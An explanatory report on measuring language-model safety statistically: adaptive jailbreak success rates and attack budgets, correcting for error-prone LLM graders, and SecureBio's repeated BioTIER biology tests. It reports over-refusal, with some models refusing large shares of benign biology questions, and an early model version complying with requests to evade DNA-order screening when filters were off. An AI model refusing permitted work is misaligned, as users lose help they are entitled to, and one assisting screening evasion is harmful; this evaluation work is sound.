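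Over-refusal can be less harmful when it is inconsistent, although Anonto and colleagues treat inconsistency as a defect. If a model refuses every harmless request 5 percent of the time at random, a user who asks twice is refused both times only 0.25 percent of the time. If the model always refuses the same 5 percent of requests, asking again never helps. For harmful requests, inconsistency is worse, because a persistent attacker gets more from a model that occasionally complies with every prompt than from one that always complies with the same few.

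### Attackers who learn from the answers

The bounds for random repetition and innocent rewording rely on tries that resemble the ones in the test. An attacker can instead use each answer to choose the next try.

Suppose a request has 1,000 possible wordings, and exactly one of them gets harmful help. A tester who picks wordings at random will measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent, and someone making 100 random tries would find the weak wording about 10 percent of the time. Now suppose an attacker can use each refusal to rule out half of the remaining wordings. After ten refusals only one is left, so the attacker is certain to succeed by the eleventh try. The measured failure rate is correct, but it doesn't predict how often an attacker will succeed when each refusal improves their chances.

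Real models are harder to search than this, but adapting the attack still makes a large difference. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. According to Cisco, which published the report and sells security products, attack success rates across 15 models ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent with single messages and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent when the attacker could adapt over several messages.

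Current models still fail often enough on single attempts for repetition to matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, updated on 2 December 2026, reports the chance that an attack gets past a model's safeguards within one attempt:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

With GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4 percent rate on chemical weapons, 100 independent attempts at each request could succeed at least once on anywhere from 1.4 to 76 percent of requests. An attacker who adapts could exceed 76 percent.

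Attackers also differ in skill. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. If everyone had the same chance on every attempt, 94 percent of people would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Participants made more than 1,200 attempts on average, but only about a quarter of them ever succeeded. Many may have given up early, but a minority was probably also much better at this than the rest. A developer can therefore infer little from the average success rate per attempt about what a skilled attacker could do.

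### Making the attack budget part of the claim

A tester can make a claim about how well a model withstands a particular attacker with a fixed number of tries, but no test can show that the model will withstand every possible attacker. The whole attack on one request, including all its adaptations, counts as a single trial. If an automated attacker gets 100 tries on each of 299 randomly drawn requests and never succeeds, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that this attacker would succeed on fewer than 1 percent of such requests within 100 tries. The tries within an attack don't need to be independent, because the tester only counts whether the attack as a whole succeeded.

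The budget can also be measured in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its own automated tools would have to spend to find a reusable attack, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000. Cost is a sensible measure for reusable attacks because an attacker pays for the search once and can then use the result on many requests or share it.

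Real attackers don't have to use the tester's tools or stop at the tester's budget. FAR.AI says that its results don't certify a model as safe. Its headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expertise increased the number of reusable attacks about tenfold. A budget claim also goes out of date quickly as attack tools improve and get cheaper, so it should include a date and a description of the attacker. Even so, another tester can check a claim like "this tool found nothing for $14,000 in July 2026", unlike a claim that a model is "resistant to attack".

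A developer can partly enforce the budget by limiting how often people may try. Davidov and colleagues suggest that their bounds could help to set such limits. If a service suspends an account after 20 refusals, an attacker needs a new account for every 20 failed attempts. But a user with only harmless requests would also be suspended after about 400 questions if the over-refusal rate were 5 percent, so the test on the benign set should count suspensions as well as refusals.

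## Grading by another language model

The calculations so far assume that the responses are graded without mistakes. People can check the 600 responses in the Chinese test by hand, but 299 requests with 100 tries each produce 29,900 responses, and most testers would use another language model to grade that many. The grader sometimes flags an acceptable response as harmful. If it does so 2 percent of the time, the measured harmful compliance rate is 2 percent even for a model that never gives harmful help, and adding prompts doesn't lower that rate.

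A tester can measure how often the grader errs and allow for it. This works well for loose limits and badly for strict ones.

### A test that allows for the grader's mistakes

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a pass mark for tests graded by another language model. The test starts from the hypothesis that the tested model's true failure rate *R* is at or above the limit α. The tested model passes only if its results would be unlikely under that hypothesis, with a consumer's risk of 5 percent.

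The tester needs two sets of responses. Both people and the grader label a small calibration set, which shows how often the grader is wrong. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags. The grader alone then labels a much larger set. If the model is exactly at the limit, the grader should flag this share of the large set:

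$$\alpha' = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha$$

This shifted limit replaces the original one. Because chance affects both sets, the model has to come in below it by a margin. It passes if the flagged share is lower than the critical value

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \alpha^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$

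Here $n_J$ is the size of the large set, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and acceptable responses in the calibration set. The term with $n_J$ accounts for chance variation in the large set. The terms with $n_1$ and $n_0$ account for uncertainty about the grader's true and false positive rates, so a small calibration set makes the test stricter.

The 5 percent risk is approximate. Feng, Shen and colleagues prove that any excess over 5 percent shrinks as the sets grow, but warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as they are for any model that meets a strict limit. They also warn against trying several graders on the calibration set and keeping the best one, because its error rates would then look lower than they are.

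People have to label the calibration set anyway, so a tester could skip the grader and count the failures in that set. With large samples, the grader makes a good model more likely to pass only if

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{R(1-R)}\left[\alpha^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{R} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{1-R}\right].$$

A perfect grader always meets this condition. When *R* is small, the right side becomes large and even a good grader may fail it.

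In simulations with a 25 percent limit, 100 human-graded responses and 10,000 model-graded ones, the consumer's risk stayed under control, and the model grader helped only if it was accurate. Feng, Shen and colleagues found the same with small models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and with responses from the chatbot Alpaca-7B.

The paper also compares its test with an "oracle" version, in which the tester knows the grader's error rates exactly. The oracle version passed more good models than any practical method. This difference, which the paper calls the oracle gap, arises because practical methods must estimate the error rates from a limited number of human labels. At strict limits, the gap can determine whether a model passes.

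### One grader, two limits

Suppose a grader flags 90 percent of harmful responses and 2 percent of acceptable ones, according to a calibration set of 50 harmful and 500 acceptable responses. It then grades 10,000 new responses. The formulas give these figures for a limit of 1 percent and a limit of 5 percent:

| | 1% limit | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted limit | 2.88% | 6.40% |
| Variance from the large set (millionths) | 2.8 | 6.0 |
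| Variance from the true positive rate | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Variance from the false positive rate | 38.4 | 35.4 |
| Critical value | 1.82% | 5.29% |
| Flagged share for a flawless model | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Flagged share for a model that fails 2% of the time | 3.76% | 3.76% |

The grader is expected to flag 2 percent of a flawless model's responses, which is above the critical value for the 1 percent limit. Such a model passes only about 10 percent of the time if the calibration set gives the grader's exact error rates, and about a third of the time once random variation in the calibration set is included.

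Almost all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Ten false alarms in 500 acceptable responses are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 3.6 percent, so the tester can't distinguish a 1 percent failure rate from an error of that size. Grading a million responses instead of 10,000 would raise the critical value only from 1.82 to 1.86 percent. If the tester knew the error rates exactly, the critical value would be 2.6 percent and a flawless model would almost always pass. For a flawless model to pass 95 percent of the time with estimated rates, people would have to grade about 4,200 acceptable responses.

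Instead of using the grader, people could grade 299 responses and allow no failures. This test has the same consumer's risk, and a flawless model always passes it if the people make no mistakes.

With the 5 percent limit, the grader is good enough. It would flag an expected 3.76 percent of responses from a model that fails 2 percent of the time, well below the critical value of 5.29 percent, and the model would pass about 99 percent of the time. But even at this limit the grader adds little, because the same model would pass about 98 percent of the time if people graded 550 of its responses at random and allowed up to 18 failures.

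A tester should therefore compare the limit with the uncertainty in the false positive rate before choosing a grader. A false positive rate of 2 percent, measured on 500 acceptable responses, is uncertain by about one percentage point. That is tolerable under a 5 percent limit, but it is as large as a 1 percent limit.

### Having people check the flags

The same grader is more useful if people check every response it flags as a failure. Their checks remove the false alarms, so the false positive rate in the formula becomes zero, but the grader still misses some failures. With a true positive rate of 90 percent, the 1 percent limit becomes a 0.9 percent limit on confirmed failures, and the critical value is 0.73 percent, or 73 confirmed failures in 10,000 responses.

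If a model fails on 0.5 percent of responses, the grader flags about 244 of its 10,000 responses, and people confirm about 45 of those as harmful. The model passes this test almost every time. It would pass only 22 percent of the time under the plan with 299 human-graded responses, which takes a similar amount of human work.

People review only the responses that count against the model. Lowering the limit to allow for harmful responses the grader misses makes this fair, though it might seem to break the FDA's rule against selective retesting. The adjustment works only if the grader catches 90 percent of this model's harmful responses. If it caught half, a model that failed 1.4 percent of the time would have about 70 confirmed failures and would probably pass. A good model also gives few harmful responses, so the 50 calibration examples would have to come from other models or from deliberate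 attacks.

### Correcting the rate

A tester who wants an estimate of the failure rate, and not just a pass or fail, can solve the equation for the shifted limit in reverse. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend doing this for every published score. In terms of failures, their formula is

$$\hat R = \frac{\hat p - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}},$$

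where $\hat p$ is the share of responses that the grader flags. With the grader above, a flagged share of 3.76 percent gives (3.76 − 2)/0.88, or 2 percent.

The correction comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

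Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both sets of responses. In their simulations, it contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected score almost never did. They also advise against splitting the calibration labels evenly by default. For a model that rarely fails, nearly all the labels should go to acceptable responses, because false alarms cause most of the uncertainty.

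They also give a condition for when a grader is worth using. For a grader that is equally accurate on both kinds of response, the condition implies that it must be right at least 96 percent of the time to beat human grading alone when the model being tested fails 5 percent of the time. If the model fails 1 percent of the time, the grader must be right at least 99 percent of the time. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough for that task, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

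Prediction-powered inference is the main alternative. People grade a random sample of the tested model's responses to measure how much the grading model overcounts failures. The tester then subtracts that overcount from the share the grading model flags in the large set. If the grading model flags 19 of 500 sampled responses and people find 10 failures, it overcounts by 9 in 500, or 1.8 percentage points. If it flags 3.8 percent of the large set, the corrected estimate is 2 percent. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the grading model's results get.

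Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Feng, Shen and colleagues tried variants of prediction-powered inference that usually passed more good models than their own test did, but they kept their test because it shows what kind of mistakes the grader makes.

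The drawback of prediction-powered inference is that the calibration set needs the same failure rate as the responses under test. The set of 50 harmful and 500 acceptable responses does not meet this requirement. The grader flags 55 of them and people find 50 failures, so the grader overcounts by only 0.9 percentage points. If the grader flags 2 percent of a flawless model's responses, prediction-powered inference would then estimate a failure rate of 1.1 percent, just over the limit, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives zero. Prediction-powered inference is better when the human labels come from a random sample of the tested model's own responses, but only the Rogan-Gladen correction works when someone built the set to contain enough failures.

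### How often safety graders are wrong

A 2 percent false positive rate is optimistic. Several recent papers compared a grader with human labels in enough detail to work out both error rates. *SARSteer* (2025) did so for 500 responses from models that take spoken input, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) for 270 responses to text prompts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared 855 pairs of responses that AI agents gave with and without a memory of earlier tasks. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes 1,435 responses from models that read images, all to benign prompts.

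| Responses | Acceptable ones flagged | Harmful ones missed |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 14% | 2% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory | 5% | 5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 17% | 1% |
| *Structured Visual Narratives*, benign prompts | 23% | 42% |

Published error rates can't always be used in the formulas as given. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false positive rate of 3.7 percent, which is 10 false alarms divided by all 270 responses. The formulas need the false alarms divided by the number of acceptable responses. The paper's other figures imply that only about 75 responses were acceptable, so the correct rate is about 13 percent.

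In the last row, the graders flagged 352 of the 1,435 responses, or 24.5 percent, whereas people found about 45 harmful, or 3 percent. The Rogan-Gladen correction turns 24.5 percent into about 3.3 percent. But if the tester had estimated the false positive rate at 22 percent instead of 23.4, the corrected rate would be 7 percent. Checking flags by hand also takes a lot of work, because a grader with a 14 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag about 1,400 of 10,000 responses from a model that rarely gives harmful responses.

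Attacks make grading harder because they can produce garbled, coded or fictional responses. The grader for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for instance, wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe responses and missed 16.4 percent of hazardous ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four widely used safety graders performed close to chance. The study collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On balanced samples, one grader correctly judged 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58 percent of a larger Gemma model's.

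Those figures exaggerate how bad the graders are in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any grader gets right. But the figures do show that under attack a flag may be weak evidence of harm, since people judged only 1,437 of the flagged responses to be harmful.

False alarms also build up over repeated tries. If a grader flags 2 percent of acceptable responses independently, 100 tries per request will produce at least one flag on 87 percent of requests, even with a flawless model. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that looked most successful made many attempts and kept the response most likely to be harmful. Correcting for false alarms made it the least successful. A test of success within *N* tries should therefore have people confirm the failures, or at least require several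 flags per request.

Graders react to style and answer order as well as content. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), whom *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites, found that an apology at the start of a response could shift graders' preferences by up to 98 percent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested graders that choose the better of two answers. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger graders, changed 14.7 percent of its choices when the answers swapped places, and harmless padding affected even strong graders. A developer could exploit graders' sensitivity to style, perhaps unintentionally, by training a model to sound cautious.

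A grader's accuracy also depends on what information it is given. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the work of AI agents that handle patient records. Graders given only an agent's final answer flagged 56 percent of the correct runs. When they were also given the agent's actions and the records system's responses, they flagged about 7 percent.

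### Calibration on another model's responses

Human labels are expensive, so a tester would like to measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every model. The formulas allow this only if the grader's error rates are the same for every model. They may not be, because models write and fail in different ways. If one model refuses bluntly and another discusses the topic at length but leaves out the dangerous part, the second model's responses are harder to grade.

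The table's two rows for *Remembering More, Risking More* show that the same grader flagged 35 of 772 safe responses (4.5 percent) from agents without memory and 112 of 678 (16.5 percent) from agents with memory. If a tester calibrated the grader on agents without memory and then tested an agent with memory whose responses were all safe, the grader would flag 16.5 percent of them, and the correction would give a harmful compliance rate of 13 percent.

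Even corrected scores can rank two models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two graders mark biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With the same calibration for both models, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the grader, and the confidence intervals ruled out a tie. The graders could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. For one grader, the gap between the true and false positive rates was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by that gap, so a small gap magnifies any calibration error. PPI++ with separate calibration for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by around 14 points.

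These were exam questions, and safety grading may be more or less stable. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap for each model, with a confidence interval, before sharing a calibration across models. This requires human labels for each model, so sharing saves much less labeling work, but a tester who skips the measurement doesn't know whether the shared calibration fits each model.

A model's skill at one kind of safety grading isn't evidence that it will be good at another. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku was the best grader on one set of prompts and among the worst on a multilingual set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in Korean but seventh in Japanese. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found graders fairly reliable on violence and unreliable on financial advice.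 The calibration set should therefore contain the same languages and kinds of harm as the test.

### Juries of graders

Some testers take a majority vote of several graders. If three graders are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 97 percent of the time. In practice, graders tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement is usually smaller.

Taking repeated verdicts from one grader adds almost nothing to its accuracy. Yang and colleagues sampled verdicts from the same model several times and found that its errors correlated at 0.66 to 0.97 on one benchmark. The smallest model's accuracy was 46.3 percent with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five.

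Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mainly on how one sentence bears on another. The number of independent votes that a jury of *k* graders is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. On the main data set it was 0.39, so nine graders were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar graders could be worth more than 2.6. The best single grader did as well as the whole jury or better. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) has a similar figure for ten other graders, which were worth 3.5.

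Safety graders seem to share mistakes as well. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of harmful request and were consistently wrong about them.

A jury can still be useful if the tester treats it as a single grader and measures the error rates of its final verdict. That measurement includes mistakes the graders share. The serious error is to count the votes as separate evidence, or to substitute agreement among graders for human labels.

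### When people disagree

All these methods treat the human label as correct, but people often disagree about harm. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 responses. One labelled 161 harmful, a failure rate of 15.3 percent, and the other labelled 103 harmful, a rate of 9.8 percent. The model grader labelled 163 harmful, so its accuracy also depends on which person is right.

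How much people disagree depends on what they are labelling. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people labelled responses to harmful requests and reached 0.96 on whether the model had complied unsafely. Agreement was 0.55 on the borderline prompts in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), and averaged 0.31 on the responses in *DisaBench* (2026), which concerns harm to disabled people. The *DisaBench* labellers disagreed about 143 of 525 responses. The harm rate was 17.5 percent among the responses they agreed on and 23.6 percent overall after another person settled the disputes, so leaving out the disputed responses would have made the models look safer.

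Human mistakes also weaken the case for grading everything by hand. Suppose a careful person wrongly marks one acceptable response in 200 as harmful. Under the plan with 299 responses and no failures allowed, a flawless model would then fail 78 percent of the time. A second person should check every failure and a random sample of the responses marked acceptable.

Clearer rules can reduce disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three language models that read the same detailed definition of harm were unanimous more often than three people. Some of the people had misunderstood the task and looked for the single best category instead of applying the definition they were given. But models that agree may share a mistake, and a definition can't establish whether its author set the boundary of harm correctly. Feng,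 Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method, which certifies a model only relative to the human labels in the calibration set. A certificate should therefore identify the written policy and who applied it.

### The two halves of a paired test

A good model rarely fails on the harmful set, so a grader's false alarms distort the measured failure rate more than its misses do. If the true rate is 1 percent, a grader that misses 10 percent of harmful responses will report 0.9 percent, while one that wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable responses will report almost 3 percent.

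On the benign set, the grader only has to recognise a refusal. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two graders matched the human verdict on refusal for 182 and 183 of 185 responses, and the verdict on unsafe compliance for 178 and 177. The graders in the audit of 21 models likewise agreed far better on over-refusal than on harmful compliance.

Partial refusals are still difficult to grade. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), people disagreed most often about whether a response was a full refusal or a harmless answer. For *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a person and a model grader sorted responses into refusal, safe help, compliance and requests for clarification, and agreed on only 68.6 percent. Of the 22 disputed responses that the person called safe help, the grader called 15 compliance and six refusals.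 Confusing a refusal with safe help changes the over-refusal rate on the benign set, but it doesn't matter on the harmful set, where both are acceptable.

A model grader's higher accuracy on refusals makes it worth using for the over-refusal half of the test. Suppose it recognises 98 percent of refusals and wrongly flags 1 percent of other responses, with 50 refusals and 500 answers for calibration and 10,000 responses to grade. Under a 5 percent limit on over-refusal, the critical value for the flagged share is 5.04 percent. If a tested model refuses 3 percent of benign requests, the grader would flag an expected 3.9 percent of its responses, and the model would pass about 99 percent of the time. It would pass about 70 percent of the time if people graded 550 random responses instead. For a paired test with a strict limit on harmful compliance, a tester should therefore let the model grade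 the benign set and assign most of the human grading to the harmful set.

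## BioTIER: a biology test repeated after release

Even with the right prompts, number of tries and grading, a test only measures how a model behaves on the day it is run. After release, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, often without changing the model's name. SecureBio, a US biosecurity group, has run its biology test BioTIER more than once on the same commercial models, so the results give some idea of how much this matters.

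### Three tiers of questions

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort 542 prompts by how dangerous an answer would be:

| Tier | Prompts | Example topic | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | No general user |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Engineering viruses in general | Verified researchers only |
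| Related Biology | 144 | Telling vaccine antibodies from those left by an infection | Everyone |

The first two tiers form the harmful set of 398 prompts, and the third is the benign set. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed unanimous approval. Marshall and colleagues then used language models to look for gaps in coverage, and the experts wrote new prompts to fill them.

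The benign set has 24 themes with six prompts each. Ten of the themes, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, are deliberately close to dangerous topics. The benign prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the harmful ones, so a model could partly tell the two sets apart by style.

SecureBio sends each prompt ten times and averages the results. If the developer's system reports that it blocked the request, the response counts as a refusal. Otherwise three small language models vote on whether the response contains the substance the user asked for. General background doesn't count, so a safe but vague response passes on the harmful set and fails on the benign one. The three graders were unanimous about 96 percent of the time, though they could share the same mistakes. Nobody checks whether the answers are correct, so Marshall and colleagues treat the harmful compliance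 rate as an upper bound on the dangerous information a user could get.

### No model met both limits

Between April and June 2026, the researchers tested 52 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 percent of the harmful prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the benign prompts.

None of the 52 would have met the Chinese limits of 5 percent on both sets. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused at least 95 percent of the harmful prompts, but they also refused 23.7 and 21.3 percent of the benign ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99 percent of the safe prompts but refused only 66 percent of the high-risk ones.

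Most of the cautious models' wrong refusals were near the danger line, as Marshall and colleagues point out, but this is only a partial defense of those models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 prompts near the line (38 percent) and 10 of the other 84 (12 percent). Those 84 are about subjects like protein engineering and stem cells, so it would exceed a 5 percent limit on ordinary biology too.

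An overall limit can also miss failures concentrated in one theme. On one theme of 12 harmful prompts, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety, 36 of the 52 models usually answered every prompt. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered six. The theme makes up only 3 percent of the harmful set, so a model could fail it completely and still meet a 5 percent limit, as with terrorism in the Chinese test.

### The same questions, weeks later

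On 2 July 2026, the researchers repeated the test on four models with identical prompts and grading. Three models' scores on the harmful set had changed substantially, while all four models' scores on the benign set stayed within about two points of their first results. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary for general readers, says that scores change "from one day to the next", but these reruns came five to seven weeks after the first runs.

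SecureBio has since begun running the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more changes, one of which happened within a week.

| Model | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harmful prompts refused | 45.5% (11 May) | 73.5% (2 July) |
| GPT-5.5 | Harmful prompts refused | 67.2% (11 May) | 52.3% (2 July) |
| Grok 4.20 | Harmful prompts refused | 80.2% (12 May) | 68.0% (2 July) |
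| Claude Opus 4.8 | Harmful prompts refused | 94.9% (28 May) | 95.0% (2 July) |
| Grok 4.7 | Harmful prompts refused | 88.5% (early October) | about 80% (early November) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Benign prompts answered | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) |

Changes like these can determine whether a model passes. Grok 4.7's harmful compliance rate rose from 11.5 to about 20 percent, so under a 15 percent limit it would have passed in October and failed in November. Claude Opus 5.5 improved a lot but remained far from passing. Its over-refusal rate fell from 62.7 to 43.3 percent, and it still refused about 99 percent of the harmful prompts.

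Users had noticed Claude's strictness before SecureBio measured it. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's post on bede.im, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic sequencing that every other model in the comparison answered. The post also describes Claude's guardrails as erratic even within one release. From impressions alone, users can't tell whether a filter has changed or they were unlucky with a particular question, which is one reason to repeat a fixed test.

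### Filter or model

When a chatbot refuses, either the model itself wrote the refusal or a separate program, called a classifier or filter, blocked the exchange. SecureBio can usually tell which from the stop reason, a code that the developer's system returns with each response. A code meaning "refusal" or "content filter" indicates a block. If the response ends normally but the graders find no real answer in it, the model itself refused.

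In May, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the model. In July, almost all were blocks, so Google had probably added a filter or made one stricter. SecureBio traced the changes in Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to blocks as well. For Claude, this fits Anthropic's statement that it had continued to reduce false positives in its safety classifiers. A change in the graders can't explain these results, because the graders never see a blocked response.

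The method relies on developers to label their blocks. If a filter replaced the answer with an apology and returned a normal code, the block would look like a refusal by the model. A filter also hides what the model would have done without it. The July scores can't show whether Gemini had become more or less cautious since May, because the filter blocked most of the relevant requests.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which this mattered. One of its tests asks an AI agent to get around the safety checks on DNA orders. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all such requests. But with the biology filters off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1 percent, whereas earlier models had refused 100 percent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request even with the filters off. Testing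 only the finished service would not have revealed that the early version would have been much more compliant for anyone who got past the filters.

Some changes come from the model rather than a filter. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran its own test of dangerous and routine biology tasks and found that a later version of Grok 4.6 did significantly better than earlier ones. Nearly all of the later version's refusals came from the model itself.

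### Telling a change from noise

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary by chance. For 144 prompts and a rate near 50 percent, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{144}} = 0.042,$$

or 4.2 percentage points. If a tester used a different random set of 144 prompts each time, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be 5.9 points, and a change of up to about 12 points could easily be chance.

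BioTIER uses the same prompts each time, which removes most of this noise because a set that happens to be hard is equally hard in both runs. The remaining noise comes from randomness in the answers, and ten tries per prompt keep it small. In the worst case, where every prompt has a 50 percent chance of a refusal on each try, the standard error of the difference would be only 1.9 points. If SecureBio's regular runs also use ten tries, the 19.4-point change in Claude Opus 5.5 is about ten times that.

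For a test with one outcome per prompt, the standard tool for such a before-and-after comparison is the exact McNemar test. It ignores prompts with the same outcome both times and looks only at those that flipped. Suppose a model gives these results on 144 benign prompts:

| | Refused in June | Answered in June |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in May | 25 | 15 |
| Answered in May | 5 | 99 |

The over-refusal rate fell from 40 in 144 to 30 in 144, or from 27.8 to 20.8 percent. Twenty prompts flipped, 15 towards an answer and 5 towards a refusal. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven in 20 tosses. With *m* flips, of which *s* went in the less common direction, it is

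$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{s} \binom{m}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^m,$$

or 1 if the flips split evenly. Here *m* = 20 and *s* = 5, so *p* = 0.041, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A test that treated the two months as separate samples would give about 0.17 and miss the change.

The same net change can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the number of flips. Ten flips that all went towards an answer would give *p* = 0.002. Thirty flips towards an answer and 20 the other way would also give a net change of ten, but *p* would be 0.20. A tester should therefore publish the number of flips in each direction as well as the two rates.

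SecureBio's post gives only the rates, but they are enough to detect a change for Claude Opus 5.5. If each prompt has one outcome, its scores correspond to about 54 answered prompts before and 82 after. The evidence for a change is weakest if all 54 flip to refusals and 82 others flip to answers, and *p* is still about 0.02. For Grok 4.7, the worst case gives a *p* of about 0.003.

The McNemar test uses one outcome per prompt in each round, so it can't directly handle ten tries. Marshall and colleagues elsewhere count a prompt as refused if the model refuses it at least seven times out of ten, which would solve that problem. But under this rule, a drop from seven refusals to six would count as a flip, while a drop from six to none would not. A better method is to calculate the change in each prompt's refusal share and test whether the average change differs from zero.

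### How much an unchanged model moves

The best way to check a before-and-after comparison is to run it on a model that hasn't changed. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeStart*, while studying a way to make models faster. Many models contain a large number of small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. The company running such a model can save time by using even fewer.

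The researchers sent 472 harmful requests to models with and without this change and had another model, Llama Guard 3, grade the responses. On Qwen1.5-MoE, with an added instruction not to refuse, the change turned 101 responses from safe to harmful. The harmful compliance rate rose from 46.6 to 65.0 percent, so only 14 responses turned from harmful to safe. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points, so a company that checked only accuracy would probably have gone ahead with the change.

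To measure noise, they ran each unmodified model four more times with the prompts in a different order. They set the temperature to zero, but some answers still changed, as in Larsen's experiment. Seven models, three ways of presenting the requests and four reruns gave 84 comparisons. The rate moved by up to 2.75 percentage points, or 13 prompts, and as many as 12.5 percent of the prompts changed label. Four of the 84 McNemar tests had a *p* below 0.05, close to the 4.2 false alarms expected by chance.

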